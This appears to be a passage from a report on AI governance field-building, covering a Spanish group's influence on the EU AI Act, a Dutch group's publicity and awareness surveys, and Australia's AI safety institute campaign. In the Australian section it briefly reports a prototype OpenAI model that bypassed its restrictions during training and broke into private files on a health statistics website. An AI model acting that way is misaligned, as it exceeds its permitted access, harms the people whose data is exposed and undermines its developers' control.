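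Bas's own papers are evidence against the stronger version, because they credit the tiered approach to other people, including Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser. In July 2023 Zenner had proposed a category of "systemic foundation models", with compute as one way to identify them. The Parliament's draft already required developers to document their training compute and made the planned AI Office responsible for setting thresholds for large training runs. By 17 October the Spanish presidency had its own category, "very capable foundation models". Bas's note on the definition uses that label and mentions a US executive order of 30 October, so it was written after the presidency had come up with the category.

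Given the timing, the note may still have made a smaller contribution. By 7 November the presidency was using a new label, "high-impact foundation models", with thresholds for the Commission to set, as Bas had recommended. The note was probably written in the week before. It may have reached Spanish officials in time to influence this choice, or they may already have decided to leave the thresholds to the Commission.

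Several larger organisations were also pushing for similar rules. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) had called for a strong Act in July, three months before ORCG's position paper. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act and foundation models* opposed letting the original developers use a legal disclaimer to escape responsibility. Amnesty International's *EU* criticised France, Germany and Italy for resisting rules on foundation models. According to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks*, researchers, think tanks and civil society groups signed a letter supporting Spain's approach. The US executive order had just introduced reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The organisations calling for stronger rules were not all independent of ORCG, since Uuk had commented on a draft of ORCG's journal paper.

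The presidency also had strong opponents. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against overlapping tiers with poorly defined thresholds. European AI companies objected in October and technology trade associations in November. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's compromise on 1 December, when ambassadors were due to discuss it. Getting those three governments to accept binding rules was probably the hardest part of the deal, and a non-profit that could barely pay its staff could do little to help with that.

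To separate ORCG's effect from everyone else's, a researcher could check when each phrase first appeared in the presidency's successive drafts and compare those drafts with dated submissions from ORCG, Zenner, the Future of Life Institute and others. An unusual phrase that appeared first in ORCG's paper and then in a Spanish draft would be strong evidence, particularly if an email showed that the drafter had received the paper before writing that draft. Interviewers could also ask the Spanish negotiators which outside documents they used before mentioning ORCG.

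The finished law is a cruder test of ORCG's influence. The Act contains none of ORCG's more distinctive requests, which were a threshold of 10^24, compulsory outside evaluation and an independent AI Office. Where the Act does match ORCG's requests, others had usually asked for the same thing. For example, both the Council's and the Parliament's drafts already covered open-source models. ORCG most likely had an effect on incident reporting, because Bas complained in October that no draft gave enough weight to developers' duties after release, and the final text includes such a duty. But other groups could easily have noticed the same gap.

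The Act would almost certainly have had a top tier and a compute threshold even without ORCG. The modest claim that ORCG supplied information is believable, and at $14,500 a month, a little influence would have justified the cost. The value of that influence also depends on enforcement, and Leicht is pessimistic about that.

### Later work in Europe and Latin America

In its first nine months the group produced four reports, four academic articles and three policy papers, according to a December 2023 summary by ORCG. Funders who had not paid for this work in time became interested afterwards. ORCG told its donors that Longview Philanthropy paid for the group's work on implementing the Act in 2024. This included joining several working groups on the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos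 Catastróficos Globales* records a grant of $110,000 for AI policy work in the EU and Latin America. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024) records another of $212,510, made in October 2024 for AI Risk Explorer, a website about AI risk scenarios. Together the two grants are almost four times the $87,000 that the group had struggled to raise in 2023.

Spain has continued to offer openings for AI policy work. La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges "action now"* (2026) reports that in May the cabinet approved a national law on the use and governance of AI, and the United Nations opened an AI governance laboratory near Valencia. The sandbox that first drew ORCG to AI policy ran until June 2026, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). ORCG was in contact with Spain's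 AI supervisory agency in 2024, so it had a way to reach the officials who apply the rules.

In Latin America, ORCG made the most progress on food security. Climate modelling suggests that Argentina could still feed itself if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. The group joined Argentina's official disaster management network, and in mid-2023 it expected the country's 2024–2030 disaster plan to be the first in the world with a section on this risk. By December, its chapter was in the working manual of one of the technical commissions behind the plan, which is real progress but falls short of a section in the plan itself.

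The model has transferred less well to AI policy in Latin America. ORCG's listed work on the subject in 2024 was a review of the region's regulation and an article on why the region matters, with no equivalent of the clauses it wrote for the EU. In Latin America, ORCG would also lack two of the advantages it had in 2023, a single negotiation covering 27 countries and a friendly government chairing it.

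In 2023 ORCG had money for food security but none for AI. In April 2025 it announced that its AI projects were funded, but that all its other work might stop unless it raised at least $55,000 within a month. The projects at risk included an attempt to add extreme food crises to Brazil's national risk plan, where the group saw an opportunity to influence policy. The AI funding was also temporary. ORCG had described its AI work as funded through 2025, and the two-year grant for AI Risk Explorer was due to run out around October 2026.

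## The Netherlands: raising public attention first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group worried about extreme AI risk, began by using newspapers to raise public attention, before it offered fellowships or proposed laws. Otto Barten, a physicist and energy engineer, founded it in Amsterdam in May 2021. The founders did most of the work and funded it themselves until 2022, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to support them.

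The Netherlands had plenty of expertise in AI. Its government published an AI action plan in October 2019, early by European standards. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) describes Dutch AI research as strong. But few people publicly discussed whether AI could cause human extinction. The Observatory counted only seven articles on the subject in the national print media in 2021, apart from its own.

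The founders thought that existential risk researchers neglected the general public. They expected greater public awareness to bring the field more talent, a greater variety of people, more private and government money, and more institutes, and to lead people who already knew of the risk to give it higher priority. They later added public support for regulation to this list. For each of these outcomes, a newspaper first has to publish an article about the risk, then readers have to believe and remember it, and some of them have to act in a way that leads a funder or politician to do something useful.

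Others in the field feared that publicity would cause panic or make the subject partisan, and early popular enthusiasm for cryonics and nanotechnology had arguably made scientists wary of both fields. The founders looked at social media responses to earlier articles on existential risk and saw no significant harm. This was a weak test, because officials can stop taking a subject seriously without readers' comments showing it.

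### Two newspaper articles

The first target was to increase the number of articles on existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25% by the end of March 2022. The group sought out academics to work with, hired a freelance press officer with journalism experience, and sent drafts to journalists who had shown interest. It placed two articles in 2021, one in *De Telegraaf* and one in *Het Parool*. These raised the total from seven to nine, a 29% increase, so the group met its target.

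There were so few articles to start from that any two would have been enough. The result shows that the group could get its own work published, but interest from other journalists would be better evidence that public debate had changed. Some of that interest came in 2022, when a leading columnist wrote about AI and existential risk and another journalist planned a major article.

The two newspapers claimed a combined readership of 1.2 million. The group cited research in which 15–20% of an op-ed's readers changed their opinion, about half of them lastingly. At that rate, the articles would have lastingly changed the opinions of 90,000 to 120,000 people if every reader of the newspapers had read them, or about 10,000 if one in ten had.

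### What a news story does to its audience

In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory tested how media coverage of AI's dangers affects people's views, in ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch participants each. Participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered the same questions again. On average, 40% ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time, with a range of 26% to 64% across the articles and videos. The mean estimated probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

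The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the experiment in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items. Awareness rose in 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist*, compared with about 30% for two from Fox News. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The group suggested trusted outlets persuade people more. However, 50 people saw each item, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points, and the items differed in content as well as outlet. An article Barten had co-written for *Time* was among the least effective at raising estimates of extinction risk.

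Neither experiment had a control group, and, as in the Condor Camp surveys, participants may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. The experiments also did not measure how long the effect lasted, although the group cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. All participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. One reader warned that its American users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

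Political scientists in Zurich have found better evidence that such stories have some effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect did not remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

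Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, as critics often argue. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

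*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that attention to immediate harms in public debate has not fallen and has sometimes grown. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. This matters most in a country with few AI governance researchers, because a ministry's only AI specialist has to decide which briefing to write first, even if the public can worry about both issues at once.

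### Rising awareness, weak motivation

The group has also tracked how many Americans think of AI without prompting. It asks them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers as aware. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results so far:

| Survey | Share who mentioned AI |
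|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Second half of 2026 | 34% |

The group calls this a rough measurement and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Some participants do not take the questions seriously, others contradict themselves, and five surveys in four years are too few to establish how fast awareness is growing. The latest survey's 300 participants again came from Prolific, so the title's claim about "the US public" is too strong. Still, if the December 2025 survey was the same size, a ten-point rise is more than chance would usually produce. Awareness has probably risen, at least among the kind of people who use Prolific.

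The Observatory can have caused very little of that rise. The group attributes the first increase to ChatGPT, and suggests that the latest came from faster progress in AI and a summer of widely reported incidents involving rogue AI. The series also covers only Americans, so it cannot show whether articles in Dutch newspapers changed opinion in the Netherlands.

People who know about a risk may still do nothing about it. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling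 of four random messages. Jobs came first, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives.

This method measures only which messages people prefer, so an existential risk message could come last and still persuade many people. Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less effort than contacting a representative. The wording mattered too, since one unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health. The authors work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, and they tested Americans before the latest rise in awareness. Even so, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups,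 which is hard to attribute to one badly written sentence.

These results are compatible with the Observatory's. Someone may believe that AI could kill everyone and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs. But if that is common, the group chose one of the hardest themes for creating political demand. Trippenbach and colleagues would start with jobs and children, hoping to make AI important enough to voters to bring about broader regulation. They have not shown that broader regulation would follow. In July 2026, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026) asked the Dutch government to study whether an AI tax could soften job losses and pay for retraining. Such a tax could help workers a great deal, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

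### An evening with two members of parliament

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory also tried to reach politicians directly by holding a public debate at Pakhuis de Zwijger, an Amsterdam debating centre. The event filled all 320 seats. The group spent less than €2,000, mostly on the venue, and two senior team members each put in about four weeks of work. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, gave the main talk by video link. The panel included two members of parliament, Queeny Rajkowski of the centre-right VVD and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals.

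The organisers chose not to invite anyone sceptical of existential risk because sceptics could already make their case elsewhere. Several people in the audience said afterwards that they would have liked more disagreement. A sceptic might also have helped the politicians prepare for the opposing arguments they would face once they proposed something.

Both members asked for a follow-up meeting, and one suggested discussing "what politics should do", which was a good result for €2,000. But the organisers did not expect the two to develop policy themselves, because AI was only one of about fifty issues they had to deal with. Rajkowski, at least, was interested before the debate. In March she had proposed a motion on reducing AI's risks to society (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie*, 2023).

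### What changed in The Hague

The clearest candidate for a policy result also came before the debate. On 28 March 2023, in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked the government to consider how to encourage new AI safety research, for instance through the national research council, NWO. Parliament accepted the motion unanimously, according to *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, Pakhuis de Zwijger's announcement of a second debate, at which Dekker-Abdulaziz spoke.

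The Observatory had published Dutch op-eds in 2022 recommending extra AI safety research, so it may have contributed to the motion. However, the motion cites an earlier warning from the government's scientific council, the WRR. The motion also describes alignment as keeping AI consistent with society's norms and values, and does not mention extinction. ChatGPT had been released four months earlier, and parliament was considering several other motions on AI. Dekker-Abdulaziz could well have proposed the same thing without having read the Observatory's work.

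The motion also set no budget or deadline, which made it easy to satisfy. In January 2024 ministers presented their policy on generative AI in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024). They wrote that large investments in safe AI had already taken place and pointed to an existing centre where companies, government and researchers work together. The risks they listed included discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, market power and energy use, but not human extinction.

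The ministers were also exploring an AI advisory body. Twenty months later, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra were still calling for a council of independent experts because they thought the government had a blind spot on AI (*Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, 2025). In April 2026, Heijmans and colleagues wrote that the country had not yet created a government-wide structure for governing AI.

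The cabinet's international AI strategy, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, followed in July 2026. The government traces it to a promise it made in response to a motion by Six Dijkstra in May 2024. In the strategy, the cabinet says it will seek to join the international network of AI testing bodies and explore whether a Dutch AI safety institute is desirable and feasible. Australia, where campaigners had pressed for such an institute, already has one. As in South Africa, the government turned to people it already knew. To prepare the strategy, the foreign ministry commissioned Heijmans and colleagues at Clingendael, an established institute for international relations.

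After the United States cut off access to two Anthropic models in June, two members of parliament sent the government a long list of questions. The government's reply, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026), is mostly about dependence on American companies, European computing capacity and cyber security. One American decision had created more specific political demand than five years of articles about extinction, and people with a plan for securing access to AI could use that demand.

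### Proposals for other governments

The member of parliament who wanted to discuss what politicians should do was asking for a prepared proposal. In November 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory published fifteen in *AI Policy Proposals* (2023). The first was a pause on training any model larger than GPT-4, with training limited to about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, starting in the United States and Britain. Others included licences for frontier models, tracking of the hardware used to train them, referendums on superintelligence and an international AI agency.

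A Dutch politician could have acted alone on a few of these proposals, such as public funding for AI safety research or official recognition of extinction risk. But most of the proposals were only a paragraph or two long and had no draft clauses or cost estimates. Dutch officials were negotiating the EU AI Act at the time and could have used clauses like ORCG's on audits or model evaluations.

The Observatory's later policy work is more detailed but even less directed at the Dutch government. In November 2024 it proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME, building on the idea of commitments that take effect if frontier systems show dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals published since 2023 and then develops this one. Leicht's objection applies here because the treaty would achieve little unless the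 United States and China joined.

The group's own research capacity has grown a little. An intern at the Existential Risk Observatory worked on *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), and the group's *Solving the Right Problem* reviews how researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. This work is useful, but it comes from a few people at one organisation. The group has measured the effects of its publicity only as changes in survey answers minutes after a news story, which are little evidence of whether more people in the Netherlands now work on AI governance.

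The next scheduled opportunity is the Dutch presidency of the EU in 2029, which the cabinet wants to use to strengthen the EU's external AI policy. A new team that needs three years to prepare would have to start in 2026.

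## Australia: an advocacy group and the creation of an AI safety institute

Australia announced an AI safety institute on 25 November 2025, after a small charity called Good Ancestors had lobbied on AI safety for more than two years. The charity had also asked for an AI Act with mandatory guardrails (legal duties on those who develop or deploy high-risk AI), but the government abandoned that idea at about the same time.

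Australia had plenty of AI researchers. The national science agency, CSIRO, has a data science arm called Data61, the University of New South Wales has an AI institute, and the non-profit Gradient Institute has advised on responsible AI since 2019. But far fewer people studied how to govern frontier AI. Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report* notes that until recently no Australian body was dedicated to researching or measuring AI's capabilities and risks. Some of the best-known Australians in the field, such as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, worked abroad.

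### A charity run by a former official

Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where he worked on the COVID-19 response, cyber security and counter-terrorism. He was also a senior political adviser. The group therefore began with someone who already knew how a government department makes decisions, which should have helped it get started faster. His colleague Luke Freeman used to run Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and another colleague, Emily Grundy, researched AI governance at MIT.

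Good Ancestors says in a funding appeal on Manifund that it puts about 80% of its effort into AI safety and the rest into pandemics and other disasters. It says it takes on a project when it sees a chance of significant impact, an open policy window and something useful it could contribute.

The appeal gives no total budget, so outsiders cannot work out what the campaign for an institute cost. It does list a 2025 grant to Good Ancestors from ACX Grants, a small-grants programme, and funding from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on new kinds of AI risk. The group finds fundraising hard because Australia has restrictive charity laws and few large philanthropists, while most international funders concentrate on the United States. It also tries not to take more than half its money from one donor.

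### Adapting, campaigning, briefing

The group first looks for proposals in research or in other countries and adapts them to Australia. In a campaign from May 2026, for example, it adapted a rule that several governments are moving towards, which would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. A new Australian law could take years, but Good Ancestors found that the Biosecurity Act 2015 already lets an official set conditions on import permits. In its *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), more than 120 signatories asked the agriculture minister to use that power to require screening.

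Good Ancestors also plays what it calls the "outside game", which means building coalitions and getting into the news. It does this mainly through Australians for AI Safety, a campaign it coordinates, with Sadler as spokesperson. It has also recruited church groups, trade unions, animal advocates and youth groups. In 2023 it held in-person and online workshops to help members of the public write their own submissions to a government consultation.

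The "inside game" is direct briefing of ministers, members of parliament and their advisers. Good Ancestors reports that its meetings with elected officials increased roughly tenfold in a year, though without the starting number, the new total could be ten or several hundred. Officials sometimes said they had heard similar ideas elsewhere. The group takes this as a sign that its public campaigning reaches them, but they may have heard the ideas from people who reached the same view independently. The charity's influence is also harder to trace when the method works well, because officials will remember the idea as coming from a union or a bishop.

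### Two years of asking

The campaign began in 2023, when the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, opened a consultation on safe and responsible AI. According to its *Safe and Responsible AI*, Good Ancestors asked the government to acknowledge catastrophic and existential risks and to fund safety research. It also proposed an Australian AI lab to assess models and build safe ones, a more ambitious plan than the institute Australia eventually got. Australians for AI Safety argued in an open letter to Husic that advanced AI would bring its economic benefits only if it was ethical.

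In May 2024 Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, in which governments backed work on AI safety, including through safety institutes. This gave the campaign a promise to hold the government to. Sadler gave evidence to a Senate inquiry that August, and Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024) listed the countries that already had a safety institute or were creating one, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. David Pocock, an independent senator, supported the idea, writing in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* that the inquiry had heard strong evidence for a national AI safety centre.

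Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), sent to the Treasury that January, asked for A$8 million to A$50 million a year. The group's case was now mostly economic. It argued that Australians worry about AI more than people elsewhere, and that this slows adoption of a technology that could be worth A$45 billion to A$600 billion a year by 2030. It said that an institute would build trust, and that Australia could sell testing services abroad, drawing on its experience in mining safety, aviation and food biosecurity. The submission also cited the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that pursued welfare recipients for debts they did not owe.

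The group pointed out that even A$50 million was only about 0.1% of the lowest estimate of AI's annual value. This comparison is useful only as a break-even point. At that cost and estimate, the institute would pay for itself if it raised the value of AI to Australia by about 0.1%. It is doubtful that it would do so through public trust, since only 9% of 2,010 people surveyed for Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) had heard of the institute or the government's National AI Plan.

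In March 2025, before a federal election, Australians for AI Safety published another open letter calling for the institute and an AI Act. It also published a scorecard of the candidates' positions in each electorate. Good Ancestors explained the timing by citing forecasts of about a 40% chance that neither main party would win a majority, which would have given small parties and independents more influence. Labor won a majority, so the group lost that possible source of influence. The group claimed in *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* that tens of thousands of people had used the scorecard, but this does not show that it changed anyone's vote.

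After the election, Tim Ayres replaced Husic. Good Ancestors sent the new ministers a white paper and its open letter. Six months later, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, announced the institute in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025).

### A branch with no powers

The most exact account of the institute comes from ministerial briefings that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) lists funding of A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. The four-year average of A$7.45 million a year is slightly below the lowest figure Good Ancestors had asked for.

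The institute is a branch of the department. One of its four teams tracks new risks, another tests advanced models, a third advises agencies on safe practice, and the fourth deals with regulators. The institute has no statutory powers, does no enforcement and does not advise the public directly. The February briefing describes each team's work but does not give staff numbers.

Officials planned to have the institute's testing capability working by 30 April 2026. Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI, became the institute's first head a few weeks before a Senate hearing in June. The institute had still not launched when she was appointed, according to *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*.

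The Australian AI Safety Institute's early work includes research with the Gradient Institute on what can go wrong when AI agents interact, and with CSIRO on alignment (Weatherall 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). The institute also has in-house technical specialists and agreements with frontier AI companies, according to its *About us* page. On 25 May it agreed with its British counterpart to share information and research, and the two may exchange staff (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*).

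Some of this would have happened without a new body. The department had already funded Gradient's August 2025 report on multi-agent risks, and Australian researchers had taken part in the international network's joint tests of AI models. The institute gives this work a permanent budget and a team that ministers can consult directly, which is an improvement on commissioning one project at a time.

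Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, thinks the institute is far too small. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, she writes that Britain's institute gets 16 times as much money and could therefore test Anthropic's Mythos model early, while Australia could not. The gap with Singapore and Canada is much smaller. Weatherall puts Singapore's budget at about A$11 million a year and Canada's at A$50 million over five years. On those figures, Australia spends about a third less than Singapore and a quarter less than Canada. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that Ayres defended the institute at the June hearing, saying it would have features comparable to its peers'.

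### Why the guardrails failed, and what replaced them

Husic's department proposed the guardrails in a paper in September 2024, after a long consultation. The paper defined high-risk AI, listed ten guardrails and offered three ways to put them into law, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The guardrails would have imposed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on companies that supplied or deployed AI for high-impact uses in any part of the economy.

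The government dropped the proposal after the change of minister. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* reports that the government gave almost no explanation, although its own consultation had found existing laws inadequate. Husic, no longer in the cabinet, continued to argue for an economy-wide law. The National AI Plan, published a week after the institute's announcement, relied on existing laws and regulators instead. In February 2026 the government also scrapped an AI expert body that it had spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up.

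The main difference between the two demands was that an institute needed only government funding and a few months of recruitment, while the guardrails needed an act of parliament that companies across the economy would have had to comply with. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reports that the Business Council of Australia had called for an institute and that the main trade union federation welcomed it.

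An American trade association whose members include Google and Meta also opposed the guardrails. In Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, Sadler described how it had complained about them to the Trump administration in March 2025 while asking the administration to take up another Australian technology law in trade talks. He predicted that an AI Act might face a "rocky political path" and that an institute would avoid those risks, and he was right about both for at least the next year.

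Experts supported both proposals, so their support explains little of the difference. The Australian Academy of Science had backed the guardrails and an AI Act in 2024 and urged the government to act quickly, as it recalls in *To make AI work for Australia's interests*. Since ministers never explained their decision, it is unclear whether American pressure, the cost to business or Ayres's own views mattered most.

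Campaigners who ask for both an easy measure and a difficult one risk giving a government an excuse to grant only the easy one. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the institute as support for the decision to rely on existing laws. Ministers could point to the institute when critics asked about the lack of an AI Act. But there is no sign that Ayres would have passed one if nobody had asked for an institute, so the campaign probably lost little by separating the two requests.

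The government then changed its mind about legislation. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory national AI standards and an Office of AI in his own department. The initial plans, described in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, largely concerned energy and water for data centres, and copyright protection for Australian creators.

An incident that the government learned of in September most likely led to the added safety duties for AI developers. In June, a prototype OpenAI model had bypassed its restrictions during training and broken into private files on an Australian health statistics website. OpenAI reported this three months later, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

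On 10 November the government promised to require frontier AI companies to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, accept independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) traces each of these duties to advice that a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister a month earlier. There is no draft law yet, and the government has not defined "frontier AI company". It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

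The new plan differs from the 2024 guardrails in whom it would bind. A bank that uses AI to assess loans could have had duties under Husic's proposal, but it would have none under the new plan unless it also built frontier models. The new plan is closer to the concern about catastrophic risk that brought Good Ancestors into the debate. Leicht's objection also applies more strongly to it, because most of the companies it would bind are American.

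### Who can take credit for the institute

The Seoul Declaration is the most obvious rival explanation for the institute's creation. On the day of the announcement, Ayres called the institute a commitment that Australia had signed up to in Seoul. The department's briefing from the day before also mentions the declaration and the statements from the Bletchley and Paris summits.

However, Australia had signed the commitment 18 months earlier and had not acted on it. The wording may not have strictly required an institute, since the institute's own website describes it only as a commitment to advance the science of AI safety. Good Ancestors told the Treasury, the public and the candidates that it obliged Australia to have an institute, and that Australia was the only signatory that had not yet met this obligation. By November 2025 a minister was describing the commitment in the same way. Recasting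 a vague promise as a specific obligation is the contribution by Good Ancestors that best fits the dates, although Ayres could have got this reading from his own officials.

Several other organisations have claimed a share of the credit. *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), from the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), welcomed the announcement as the government taking up ATSE's recommendation. The report containing that recommendation had come out only the week before, when the department was already well advanced in planning the institute's structure, computer systems and recruitment, so it cannot have prompted the decision. ATSE's earlier calls may have helped, but the Business Council's support probably mattered more, because it made an institute difficult to dismiss as a burden on business.

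Gradient has a better claim to influence. It made four formal submissions from July 2023 onwards and worked with Good Ancestors on a paper and a joint presentation to the department in Canberra. It acknowledges that many organisations contributed. Its account is also the best outside evidence for Good Ancestors' influence, because it shows that the charity briefed the department that later created the institute. But Gradient has an interest in describing this work as influential, and neither group has cited an official who says the briefing changed anything.

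The change of minister could have made an institute more or less likely. Husic might have created one as well as the guardrails if he had stayed. Ayres had decided against new laws, so he needed something to offer people who worried about AI, and an institute cost very little. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) reports that the institute fulfilled a promise Labor had made before the election. If Labor made that promise in reply to the scorecard, the campaign deserves more credit, but the promise may have been the one made in Seoul.

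Good Ancestors claims on Manifund that the government has used its briefs in internal decisions, changed the rules of a fund so that it can pay for work on catastrophic risks, and adopted some of its ideas in official reviews. Its list of successes there does not mention the institute. The group says it cannot publish all its evidence. This is reasonable, since officials would stop talking to a group that named them, but a group with little influence could say the same. A large donor could ask to see the evidence in confidence or call a few of the officials. The released briefings do not settle how much influence the group had, because the department blacked out passages that record its deliberations.

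Australia would probably have set up an institute within a few years anyway, because its closest allies had one, it had signed the declaration, and hardly anybody objected. Good Ancestors may well have led it to do so sooner. Even a year would have helped, because the institute was running by the time the government learned of the OpenAI incident, so ministers could ask it to assess frontier models instead of creating a new body.

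### Could the institute find staff?

In late 2025, Good Ancestors asked 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy what would attract them, or people like them, to the institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports the results. Strong international connections were the biggest attraction, chosen by 67.9%. The survey also found that 58.2% wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias, while 30.6% wanted it to cover only catastrophic risks and 11.2% only the broader harms.

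The answers about deal breakers were less encouraging. Ninety per cent of respondents would be put off by an overly bureaucratic culture, and more than half by a budget below A$10 million a year. According to the blog Failure First, 77% recommended at least A$25 million. The government had already decided to put the institute inside a department, under ordinary public service rules, and gave it less than A$10 million, which, going by their answers, was enough to deter more than half of the respondents from working there.

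Survey respondents who called a small budget a deal breaker may not have meant it. The answer committed them to nothing, and those who wanted a bigger institute had a reason to give it. Good Ancestors also wanted a bigger institute. The published figures do not show how many respondents lived in Australia, could have done technical work, or would have applied.

The survey is better evidence that a pool of candidates existed. If each employee cost A$250,000 a year, the institute's entire budget would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Even if only one in five of the 139 had been suitable and willing, they could have filled most of those posts. Australia probably had enough people for an institute of this size by the time the opportunity arose, though not necessarily enough with the rarest skills. In its *AI Safety Research Scientist* advertisement, the institute asked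 for hands-on experience of frontier AI safety research, which few employers in Australia could have provided.

Another worry was who would lead the institute. On the day of the announcement, Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, asked for a head who focused on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley. The government chose Conroy, who has a background in philosophy and the air force. She told a forum in July that she planned to work on frontier risks as well as immediate harms, especially those affecting vulnerable people, which is close to what most respondents had wanted.

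The new legislation will need many more specialists. The parliamentary committee's final report, released around the start of December 2026, recommends more money for the institute and "employee-like access" to AI companies' systems for evaluators, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, had already asked where the people to test the models would come from. If parliament passes the law in 2027, a group that started training evaluators now would have perhaps a year or two before the regulator needed them.

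## Southeast Asia: training officials and pooling expertise across a region

Laos may never support a research community in AI governance. It is cheaper for a government in that position to train the officials who already make decisions about AI, or to share specialists with its neighbours. Southeast Asian governments and their partners have been trying both.

Officials already have salaried jobs, so training them avoids the problem of finding work for people after the course, which defeated many field-builders in Japan and East Africa. But governments move officials between posts. If a ministry trains six officials and a third of its staff change posts each year, only two or three of the six will still be in place after two years. The ministry would have to train two new people every year to keep six.

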